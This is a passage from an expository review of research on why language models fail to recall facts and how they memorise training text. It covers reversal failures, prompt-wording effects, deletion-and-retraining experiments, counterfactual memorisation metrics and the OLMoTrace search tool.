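The researchers then used a language model to rephrase and reverse the training sentences, and added the new sentences to the training set. Fine-tuning then worked about as well as the prompt. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also got large improvements by training models on text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. They argue that even training on the entire internet would not fix the problem, because words and facts are unevenly distributed. As in the Korvath example, a reversal failure therefore also counts as missing data, although a program can derive the missing text from the existing training data.

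Models may be better at reversing facts learned in pre-training than these experiments suggest. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' datasets, the facts formed a large network of categories and properties, and fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Other sentences in the dataset could have helped the model infer the answers, as other text could for many real facts.

### Teaching the wording before the fact

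A reversed question has a different answer from the one the model learned to produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, kept the answer and the direction the same and changed only the wording. They asked whether a model that completes "The capital of X is" but fails on "- Capital of X:" has learned the fact too weakly or has never learned to retrieve it from a prompt formatted as a list item.

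In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns a fact and its wording together, so Jang and colleagues split the training into two stages. They invented 2,000 countries and their capitals, 1,000 for each stage. In the first stage, they trained one copy of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, on plain statements such as "The capital of A is B". They trained another copy on the same facts in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, an exchange between a user and an assistant, and a command to name the capital. Both copies got the same amount of text about the facts.

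In the second stage, both copies trained on the other 1,000 facts, with the same text in the same order. Each fact appeared about eleven times, always as a statement, scattered among Wikipedia passages. Any later difference in the models' answers about these facts must therefore come from the first stage. The researchers repeated the whole procedure eight times and tested the models on 300 of the new facts. The table gives the average percentage of capitals each model produced correctly.

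| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

The two models did equally well on the trained wording and gave the right answer about the same probability, so the researchers could detect no difference in how strongly they had learned the facts. But on the list form, one model failed every time and the other almost never failed.

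*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found that most recall failures after fine-tuning were mismatches of format or length, which a strict grader might count as ignorance. That does not seem to be the problem here, because Jang and colleagues also checked whether the model ranked the right capital above the 1,999 others, and the gap between the trained wording and the list form was just as clear.

Training on the facts for four times as many updates in the second stage did not help the statement-only model, which still scored 0.0% on the list form in every run. Practice with the wording did help, even when the facts used for practice were false. When the first stage paired each country with another country's capital, the model later gave the right capital for 63.9% of the new countries in the list form. The figure was 90.0% when the first stage covered currencies instead of capitals. The false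 facts may not be the cause of the lower score, because the training set that contained them used only one form and the two sets differed in length.

The transfer was narrower than the 97.7% suggests, because the list form is the first stage's "Capital of A:" with a dash in front. "X capital:" and "X's capital is", which share no two-token sequence with the first-stage forms, improved much less. The model had learned to answer about an unfamiliar country after a familiar run of words, but it was still far from being able to answer however the question was worded.

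The statement-only model depended heavily on the last few words of the prompt. Jang and colleagues wrote 16 prompts whose endings matched the training sentence to varying degrees. Average accuracy was 2% when only the last word matched, 42% when the last two did, 59% for three and 97% for four. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the question made no difference. This is close to memorising a sentence and using the end of the prompt as the cue for the next word.

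### The state just before the answer

A model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token of a prompt and revises it through a series of layers. Jang and colleagues gave the statement-only model the list form and, at one of the early layers, replaced the hidden state at the last token before the answer with the one the same model had computed for "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. When they put the state from the list form into the ordinary statement instead, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 2.3%.

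To test whether the transplanted state carried the answer with it, the researchers took the state from a prompt about a different country, and accuracy still reached 95.1%. With a state from a prompt about currency, accuracy was 94.6%. Neither state could contain the capital of X, so the model must have retrieved the answer from its own parameters once the state was right.

Much of the effect comes from the single word "is". Rewriting the prompt as "- Capital of X is" raised accuracy to 94.8% without replacing any of the model's internal states. At the layer used for the figures on a different country and on currency, even a state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4%. Two layers later, the state from the weather prompt restored only about 2%, while states from prompts about a country still restored 70 to 78%, so by then the state held more than the last word.

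In a further experiment, the researchers changed the state during learning. They put the statement-only model through the second stage again with the same sentences. Before each answer, they chose at random whether to add a small shift towards the list, label or question form, or to leave the state alone. They had calculated the shifts from the first-stage facts, and they switched them off before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate any shift, rose from 2.4% to 94.3%. Random shifts of the same size raised it only to 10.0%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a stronger model, random shifts raised accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2% and targeted shifts raised it to 99.3%, so some of the benefit there may come from variety of any kind.

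The state a model is in when it learns a fact thus helps determine which questions will later get the model to recall it. This would explain why repeating the same sentence more times did not help, since each repetition ties the fact to the same state.

### Repairing an error with text about something else

Suppose a developer investigates why the statement-only model fails on "- Capital of X:". The training text states the answer outright about eleven times. The model answers correctly when the question is reworded, and adding more copies of the statement doesn't help. These results point to failed generalisation. But the developer could also have prevented the error by adding text to the first stage, which makes it a case of missing data. None of that text would need to mention X or its capital, so a search limited to documents about X would never reveal what was missing. Which label applies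 depends on whether text about other countries' capitals, or about their currencies, counts as relevant to the question.

Reversal failures seem harder to repair in this way. Berglund and colleagues' training set included other facts in both orders, but these did not help the model reverse the facts that appeared in only one order. The successful repairs by Ma and colleagues and by Lampinen and colleagues used text about the same people or things. However, Berglund and colleagues had only 30 such facts, while Jang and colleagues had 1,000. Wang and Sun's models did learn to reverse from thousands of other facts.

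O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* that text about other facts can also determine whether a model keeps one it has learned. They taught Qwen3-4B an invented fact, then ten more one at a time, each through either a repeated statement or 24 varied examples. The model then answered only 8 to 9% of questions about the original fact correctly if the later facts came as repeated statements, compared with 44 to 48% if they came as varied examples. How the original fact had been taught made no clear difference.

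In a longer run of 20 facts, the researchers looked at 54 cases in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact. In the typical case, the statement of that fact still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. The model had retained something of the fact, though a higher probability for one sentence is much less than usable knowledge.

Jang and colleagues' experiments all fine-tune small models, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, on invented facts. One of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 60.3% on the list form without help from the first stage, presumably because its pre-training data included many lists. Leading models have been trained on far more kinds of wording, so this failure should be rarer in them, and the experiments are better evidence that it can cause errors than of how often it does.

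### One fact, several tasks

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for something similar in pre-training, using real facts. They tracked 230 facts, such as countries' capitals and the instruments that musicians play, across 105 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, from early pre-training to the finished assistant. They tested each fact in six ways, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from a list and judging a statement true or false.

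If a model stores each fact once and uses the same store for every task, a fact it can retrieve in one task should be available in any other task it has learned. In 47.9% of 1,031 testable combinations of fact and task, the fact was unavailable even though this account predicted that it would be available. The figure was 50.3% for the version with 32 billion parameters.

These percentages probably overstate the separation. Elhelo and colleagues treated a task as learned once the model could retrieve a quarter of the facts in it, and a model at that stage will still miss many facts for ordinary reasons. Tasks also differ in difficulty. Facts that the model first got right in multiple choice often failed to appear in sentence completion, as one would expect if a model can choose the right answer with only weak knowledge of the fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likewise found that recall and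 recognition emerge at different points in training, in a consistent order across model families.

The difficulty of the fact and of the task only partly explains a model's performance. Elhelo and colleagues tried to predict the log-probability of an answer by adding one number for the fact and one for the task. This failed, and particular pairings of fact and task accounted for 23% of the variation in the finished model.

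They also searched four other models for small sets of components that supported one fact in one task. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off such a set for a country's official language cut accuracy on the chosen task by 29 to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, fell by no more than 8%. Because the search favoured sets that had little effect on other tasks, it cannot establish how much of a fact's storage is shared. But the search should have failed if every task had used exactly the same components.

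The models depended less on any one set of components when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the components for a task cut accuracy on questions about landmarks by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12 to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off components for a different task reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned than when it answered directly, which suggests that it was using them. This may partly explain why thinking helped Calderon and colleagues' models recall facts they could not produce directly.

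## Deleting evidence from the training text and retraining

Jang and colleagues prevented an error by adding text to a model's training. In the reverse experiment, researchers delete the text that they think taught a model to get something right, then train the model again. If the retrained model gets it wrong, a model whose corpus never contained such text would probably make the same mistake. If the retrained model still gets it right, something other than the deleted text supports the ability.

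### From counting documents to deleting them

At first, the evidence that missing data causes factual errors was correlational. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in the training text of several open models that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

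This doesn't show that those documents taught the model the answers. The count rises with fame, and a corpus with thousands of pages on Dante and Florence will also describe Dante's life in many more wordings. The count is also crude, since when the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information.

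Questions about obscure things may also be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against human answers, and people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores show how easy the questions were to answer from a page rather than how easy the facts were to learn.

The researchers then picked 100 questions from each band of document counts and removed every matching document from C4, a large web corpus, which shrank it by about 30%. They trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on the full corpus and another of the same size on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, while both did badly on questions that originally had few.

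Deleting documents and retraining gives much better evidence of a cause, but the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would lose most on the well-covered questions anyway, because those are the ones the first model could answer. A third model, trained with a random 30% of the corpus missing, would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

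### Rerunning a short stretch of training

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to delete training text without retraining a whole model. It uses OLMo 2, whose developer publishes the training text in the order it was used, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The developer also publishes the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that calculates how much to change each parameter. Researchers can therefore return the model to an earlier point and continue its training on different text.

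The experiment used simple facts, such as that Athens is the capital of Greece. The model got a fact right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other candidates on a list. Nadkarni and colleagues treated a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got it right, provided it kept getting it right up to a later cut-off. They then used exact matching to find documents containing both names from the fact in the stretch of text just before that checkpoint, and replaced them with unrelated documents from the next stretch. The replacement nearly always had exactly the same number of tokens.

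The version with 1 billion parameters was retrained for 500 steps and the one with 7 billion for 150, five times each. The repeats were necessary because even reruns on identical text gave slightly different models, apparently because of how training divides the work among many chips.

Replacing the documents that contained both names meant changing 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in a stretch. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer to that type of question. Replacing every document that contained either name completely prevented the model from learning these facts, but it meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents, and more than half of the text in two of the four stretches tested.

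Documents that mention Greece without Athens, or Athens without Greece, seem to help the model learn the link between them. The deleted documents may have held clues that the model could use only in combination. A model that suddenly stops seeing a name may also get worse at using what it had already learned about it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. General damage is less likely, because accuracy on all the other facts hardly changed. But those facts were of the same kinds, so this check would not have detected damage to other abilities, such as arithmetic.

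The researchers also moved documents the other way, taking facts that the original model had learned in the next stretch and bringing the documents with both names forward into the current one. This is close to the retraining test for missing data. Accuracy rose in every case but never reached 100%, so these documents were only part of what the original model had learned the facts from.

Many questions can't be reduced to a pair of names. For exam-style science questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a search, to find documents, and included the right answer in the search. On one set of questions, replacing the best matches cut the larger model's accuracy from 81% to 51%, where always giving the most common answer would score 25%. Moving matches earlier in training raised accuracy from 12% to 59% on questions that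 the model had not yet learned.

One experiment targeted an error directly. It tested whether a model could tell who "she" refers to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". The answer is the developer, but a model may get this right when the pronoun is "he" and wrong when it is "she". The researchers swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned the professions concerned, which changed less than 1% of the text, and the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences narrowed. The corpus had plenty of text about developers, so the error did not come from missing data in the ordinary sense. The model had learned a real pattern in the text and applied it where it did not belong. However, the gap could have narrowed partly because the model got worse on the stereotyped sentences.

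All these reruns cover short stretches near the start of training. Support from earlier text remained in the model, and full training would repeat the same facts many more times. The results show how much a few hundred steps contributed to an answer, but not whether the whole corpus supported it.

Training a finished model on additional text is less dependable. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three assistants further on updated Wikipedia pages. The assistants repeatedly learned and forgot the new facts, learned least about rarely mentioned people and places, and usually got worse at unrelated tasks.

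### Removing a fact from one language

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) included the control that the C4 experiment lacked. They wanted to know whether a model that has learned a fact in English can use it in Persian. They continued pre-training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. They did this several times, each time removing different sentences from the Persian text.

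The test covered 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. For each fact, the researchers put five possible answers into a sentence and checked which version the model gave the highest probability. They chose plausible wrong answers, such as other major Iranian cities when the question was where an Iranian was born. Guessing would score 20%, but the original English model scored 26.0% in Persian, which is a more realistic baseline.

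The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Persian. The last two columns divide the facts by whether the same model got them right in English.

| Persian text used in training | Persian text removed (%) | All facts | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Full corpus | 0 | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6 | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
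| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5 | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Without random sentences | 7.8 | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

After every sentence naming both the subject and the answer, such as Einstein and Princeton, was deleted, the model could still answer many of the questions. This is probably because a page can name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that he died in Princeton. Neither sentence contains both names, so neither is deleted. Oji and colleagues support this explanation with the facts that the model got wrong in English, since its correct Persian answers to these are unlikely to have carried over from English. The model got 30.1% of them right in Persian after the first deletion, but only 24.4% after every sentence naming the subject was deleted. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is only about a dozen facts.

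Random removal deleted nearly as much text as removing every mention of the subjects, but it kept all sentences that named a subject or an answer, and accuracy did not fall. The drop from 46.6% to 32.4% must therefore have come from which sentences the researchers deleted, not how many.

The model trained without any Persian mention of the subject could answer in Persian only 39.9% of the facts it got right in English. The rest look like failed generalisation, since the model had learned the facts from English text but did not carry them over to Persian. But many of these errors are also cases of missing data, because the model trained on the full Persian corpus did much better. The model carried over about half the facts about subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times in the English corpus, but almost none about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times.

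Deleting every mention of Einstein also deletes the Persian spelling of his name. Persian uses a different script, so the model may fail because it does not recognise who the question is about. To test this, the researchers put the names back in neutral sentences that gave away none of the answers. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. This suggests that unfamiliar names are not the main problem, but repetition may also have lowered accuracy, because the neutral sentences came from a small pool of templates and heavy repetition can harm a model. When the researchers worded the test as questions, the model trained with the neutral sentences did slightly better than the one trained without them. It therefore isn't clear how many failures come from not recognising the name and how many from not knowing the fact.

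### Learning a construction from its relatives

Researchers can at least search the training text for the names involved in a fact. It is harder to tell which sentences a model learns a grammatical rule from, so a researcher who deletes the obvious examples may leave most of the evidence in place.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, chose a construction rare enough to remove almost completely. English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", although "a" does not normally go with a plural noun. The researchers found 2,448 examples in a corpus of about 100 million words and trained small models with and without them. A model passed a test if it preferred a correct sentence to each of four faulty versions, such as one with "a five beautiful days" or one with no article. Choosing at random would pass 6.25% of the tests (½ to the fourth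 power). The models passed about 70% when trained on the full corpus and still passed 47% when trained without the examples.

Any examples the search missed are unlikely to explain the result. Misra and Mahowald also trained models on a corpus in which they had scrambled every example into an order that English does not allow, such as "five beautiful a days". These models saw the scrambled order more than 2,000 times but passed only 37% of the equivalent tests for it. Other models learned the real construction better from no known examples, so something else in the corpus must have supported it.

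After deleting phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, the researchers also deleted related constructions to find out what else helped models learn the pattern. They removed about 63,000 examples that treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go". This lowered the models' scores for "a beautiful five days" further, as did evening out how often "a" comes before an adjective and before a number. Deleting a much larger amount of text at random did less harm. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look the most similar, had almost no effect.

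Removing the related constructions had a much smaller effect when the direct examples stayed in the corpus. Each kind of evidence can partly substitute for the other, so deleting one at a time makes both look less important than they are.

In *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues found a similar result for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the direct examples of a pattern generally had only a modest effect. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues instead used influence functions to look for the sentences that had supported these patterns.

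### Why invented words gave a different result

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*. They added sentences containing invented words to a corpus of 16 million words and tested what a small model had learned about each word's grammar. For example, a test might check whether the model prefers "X has devoted herself" to "X has devoted himself", where X is an invented word. The added sentence could be the correct sentence itself, one with the same structure ("X is painting herself") or one with a different structure ("X judges her work"). The model saw each added sentence up to 100 times.

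Sentences with the same structure helped in about half of the seven areas of grammar, though more slowly than the right answer itself did. Those with a different structure mostly did not help, and in one case did harm. A person can tell from "every lion hunts what no prey can X" that X takes an object, but the model apparently learned only that nothing came after X, and became more likely to favour sentences where X had no object.

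These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models had different tasks. Misra and Mahowald's models knew all the words and had tens of thousands of related sentences from which to learn a general pattern. Oba and colleagues' model had to learn the properties of one new word from repetitions of a single sentence. It was also a different kind of model, which fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and it trained on about a sixth as much text.

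The form of the invented words also made a large difference. The original ones were arbitrary symbols, each a single token, with no endings to show whether a noun was singular or plural. Before seeing any sentences with the new words, the model scored 47% on whether "this" or "these" should go with them, no better than guessing. When Oba and colleagues added a plural "s" to the symbols, it scored 80.5%, and with invented words that looked like English it scored about 90%. The original design had removed a clue that real words provide. That made it a cleaner test of learning from whole sentences, but it probably understates what models can do with ordinary text.

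Facts about Ilse Korvath are more like the invented words than the construction, because her name is rare and knowing about other botanists is little help in predicting her birthplace. Indirect evidence should therefore matter more for a skill or a rule than for an isolated fact. But it can matter for both, which is another reason why finding no direct examples does not show that support was missing. Anyone who searched Misra and Mahowald's edited corpus for "a beautiful five days" would have wrongly concluded that the models could not have learned the construction.

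### How much to delete, and at what cost

A wider deletion is harder to interpret because it also removes names, related facts and whatever else was in the same documents. Oji and colleagues avoided very common subjects for this reason. Sentences mentioning five of them (Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft) made up about 6% of the Persian corpus, and removing them would have distorted the language the model was learning. Wide deletions may also harm other abilities, though so far the evidence for this is weak. The C4 model was slightly worse overall but had trained for less time, and Nadkarni and colleagues replaced more than half of the text in two stretches with little effect on facts they had not targeted.

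Cost is the firmer limit on retraining. To check their results, Dai and colleagues trained 270 models of 67 million parameters each on edited text, which took about 5,700 hours on specialised chips. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so 270 runs at that scale would cost more than $50 billion and cover only 15 grammatical patterns.

Rerunning a short stretch of training takes far less compute than retraining in full, but outsiders can do it only with a release as complete as OLMo 2's. The developer of a closed model could do it privately, but would still learn only what that stretch had contributed and would have to decide in advance which documents to replace.

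## Text completed word for word

Choosing which documents to delete can be hard even when a model writes out a long passage that also appears in its training text. The model may have produced the passage without having memorised it, or it may have memorised it from altered copies that an exact search would miss.

### Three tests of memorisation

The simplest test of memorisation is to give a model the opening of a passage and check whether it continues with exactly the words that follow. A stricter test also requires the passage to appear in the training text. The strictest requires that the model would have failed if it had not been trained on the passage, and only this test matches the counterfactual definition of memorisation.

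Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the strictest test into a number. For a passage *x*,

counterfactual memorisation of *x* = average score on *x* of models trained with *x* − average score on *x* of models trained without *x*

The score is the share of tokens in *x* that a model predicts correctly when it has the true text up to that point.

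Suppose models trained on a list of Roman numerals from I to L and a string of random digits score 0.9 on both. Models that never saw the list still score 0.8 on it, because they learned to count in Roman numerals from other text, so the list's counterfactual memorisation, the difference between the two scores, is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Models that never saw the digits score only 0.1 on them, the same as guessing, so the digits' counterfactual memorisation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A model trained on both passages might reproduce both, and a search would find both in its training text, but it would have memorised only the digits to any great extent.

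Training new models for every passage would take far too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not, so the same models could be used to score every document. In a collection of news articles, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65 and a report on a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Notices about stock options scored only 0.04, because they followed a template and a model could predict one from the others.

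A low score can mislead someone investigating an error. If forty websites carry the same false sentence about Ilse Korvath, each copy will score close to zero, because models trained without that copy still have about ten of the others in their training data. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to separate rare details from common knowledge. A researcher looking for the source of an error would have to treat the forty copies as one item.

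### Cheaper estimates

Even 400 small models are a lot to train, and *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used only two. The researchers split a fine-tuning dataset in half, trained one model on each half, and compared the log-probabilities the two models gave to each token. The comparison cancels out what both models learned and leaves what each learned only from its own half. This is less direct than comparing models trained with and without one record, and the researchers applied it only to fine-tuning.

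One of their experiments bears on why models memorise. They invented files on job applicants and trained models to give each applicant's portal number. A rule that the text never stated determined this number from six details in the file. When the rule was simple, the models learned it and memorised almost nothing. When it was too hard to learn, the models stored individual numbers alongside the applicants' names and IDs. Memorisation and failed generalisation can therefore be parts of the same explanation, since a model may memorise answers because it could not learn to work them out.

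In February 2026, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a measure that needs no retraining at all. They give the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". Even if that sentence is in the training text, the model may produce the name simply because it is a common placeholder. Their measure therefore compares the probability of the ending *s* after its own opening *p* with its average probability after other openings:

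ratio = *P*(*s* | *p*) / *P*(*s*)

To estimate *P*(*s*), the researchers give the model 5,000 random passages from the training data and average the probability of *s* after each. If "John Doe" had a probability of 0.02 after the murder sentence and 0.01 on average, the ratio of *P*(*s* | *p*) to *P*(*s*) would be only 2. A passage counts as memorised if *P*(*s* | *p*) is above a chosen minimum and the ratio is above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

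Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorisation on 50 passages from Wikipedia, retraining a small model without each one. The correlation was 0.71, which leaves about half the variation unexplained. It may also overstate how well the ratio tracks counterfactual memorisation, because both scores start from the log-probability that the trained model gives the ending. The researchers recommend the ratio for ranking passages rather than as a substitute for the counterfactual score.

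The new test was then applied to larger models, OPT and Llama. An older measure had labelled some passages memorised because the models were likely enough to reproduce them, and between 55% and 90% of these failed the new test. So did about 40% of a set of passages that each appear only once in the training corpus.

The metric can identify endings that are common everywhere, but not endings that anyone could work out from the opening. For example, a model is very unlikely to write "XXVI, XXVII, XXVIII" after a random opening, but very likely to write it after "XXIII, XXIV, XXV". The ratio between the two probabilities is enormous, so the list of Roman numerals counts as memorised along with the random digits, even though a model that had never seen the list could complete it. The check on 50 Wikipedia passages would not have revealed this problem, because those passages all ended in names.

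### Completing passages after their removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran the strictest test on a large scale in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. It did so for 151,598 of these 50-token passages. They deleted every exact copy of those passages, about 0.05% of the training text, and trained a new model from scratch.

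The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. One of them, from a genealogy website, begins with a question about where "the Irish McSweeney family" came from and continues with one about its crest and coat of arms. The same site has pages on other surnames with almost identical wording, so the model could fill in the template. Another was a study guide's instructions for citing the guide. The researchers checked a random sample of the passages that the model still completed and found near-duplicates of every one in the training text.

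They also tried stricter deletion, removing any stretch of text that shared just five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The retrained model then completed only about 1% of the passages, and many of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. But this removed 31% of the training text, most of which must have had little to do with the passages.

Any test that looks for matching sequences of words must set a minimum length for a match, and no single length works for every passage. With a long minimum, the test misses near-duplicates from which a model can learn a passage, and with a short one it includes a great deal of unrelated text.

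The researchers also showed that such a test can fail completely. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, and fine-tuned models on these versions. When they replaced about half the tokens in one text with random ones, even a model with 500 million parameters learned to complete the original exactly. A search of the fine-tuning data for long stretches of the original would have found little or nothing, though the data contained the text in pieces.

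Whether the 40% were memorised depends on what counts as the source. The model completed them without the deleted copies, so those copies would score low on Zhang and colleagues' measure. But it probably needed the near-duplicates as a group, and most of the completions would have disappeared without them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found no case in which a model completed a passage without help from similar text or an obvious pattern. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at working out the missing text.

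### How much a near-duplicate counts

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much altered copies of a passage contribute to its memorisation. They further trained four small open models on artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of them. They then tested how easily someone could tell from a model's probabilities that it had trained on the original passage, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

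A copy of a 100-token passage with 10 tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. With 50 tokens replaced, the figure was 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the wording, scored 0.13 to 0.34 in one of the models. That is less than the 0.43 for a copy with 15 tokens replaced at random, which damages the meaning. Memorisation of exact wording therefore seems to depend much more on shared words than on shared meaning.

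Near-duplicates are also very common. Shilov and colleagues studied passages with about 1,000 exact copies each in SlimPajama, a public corpus from which near-identical documents had already been removed. They estimated that each passage had around 4,000 more copies that differed by at most 14 edits, so the near-duplicates probably contributed more to memorisation than the exact copies did. Many near-duplicates come from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, where little changes except the name and a few details. The passages were chosen because they were copied unusually often, and a random sentence would have far fewer near-duplicates.

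A developer who suspects that a model copied an error from a sentence in its training data might delete every exact copy of the sentence, retrain the model, and find that it still makes the error. The sentence could still be the source, because the model may have learned the error from near-copies with a different date or a missing comma.

### Inserting passages at random

Passages that appear often on the web may also be simpler or more famous than rare ones, so it is hard to tell whether a model reproduces them because of the repetition. Wei, Godbole and colleagues avoided this problem in *Hubble* (2025) by deciding at random how often each passage would appear. They trained pairs of models on the same web text and added book extracts, Wikipedia passages and invented biographies to the training data of one model in each pair. Each item appeared between 0 and 256 times. They first removed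 web pages that already contained the items, so that the counts would be right.

Passages with 16 copies should on average be no easier to predict than passages with none, so a clear difference in how well a model reproduces them must come from the copies. This is good evidence about the effect of repetition in general, but finding out whether a model memorised a particular passage would still require comparing models trained with and without it.

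The same number of copies of a passage led to less memorisation when the researchers trained the model on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. A model with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies to memorise a passage than one with 1 billion. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorised them, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than if they had been spread throughout. A passage can therefore appear many times in the training text without measurably affecting the finished model.

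Whether a passage counts as memorised can also depend on how researchers measure memorisation. After four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave that passage a measurably higher probability than it gave passages it had not been trained on. But it was no better at reproducing the passage exactly until there were 16 copies.

After 16 copies of a biography, the larger model could supply a missing detail almost every time if it had the rest of the text, but it did much worse with only the person's name. Jang and colleagues' models similarly depended on the last few words of the prompt.

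Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. With many repetitions, the larger model recalled details from the name alone better when it had learned from paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases contribute little, but they tested memory for a particular wording, while Wei and colleagues tested whether the model could retrieve a fact in a new context. Varied wording appears to help a model recall a fact, but not to help much with recalling an exact sentence. A model can therefore learn a false claim from many differently worded pages and repeat it without reproducing a sentence from any of them.

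### How OLMoTrace searches the training text

Until 2025, nobody had offered users a quick way to compare a model's answer with everything in its training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for three of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. For the largest of them, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from pre-training through to post-training. It works in five steps:

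1. It finds every run of tokens in the answer that appears word for word in the training text. A run cannot extend past the end of a sentence or line, and the tool ignores any run that is part of a longer one.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the smallest products, which tend to be long and to contain unusual words. An answer of 450 tokens keeps 23 runs.
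3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the whole answer as the search.

Reading the training text for every answer would make the first step far too slow. The developers therefore built an index, called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in dictionary order of the text that follows it. For each point in the answer, the program finds where the words from that point onwards would belong in this order. The longest match must be in one of the two neighbouring entries, just as a misspelt word would fall next to the dictionary words that share the most opening letters with it. The program searches from every point in parallel, which takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

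The developers chose this method partly because influence functions required too much computation for trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace is faster, but it measures only shared wording. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked document relevant in 63% of 98 conversations. Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when the variables in a code snippet longer than about 15 tokens are renamed, OLMoTrace often fails to rank the original first, because each new name interrupts the match.

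### A wrong date traced to post-training

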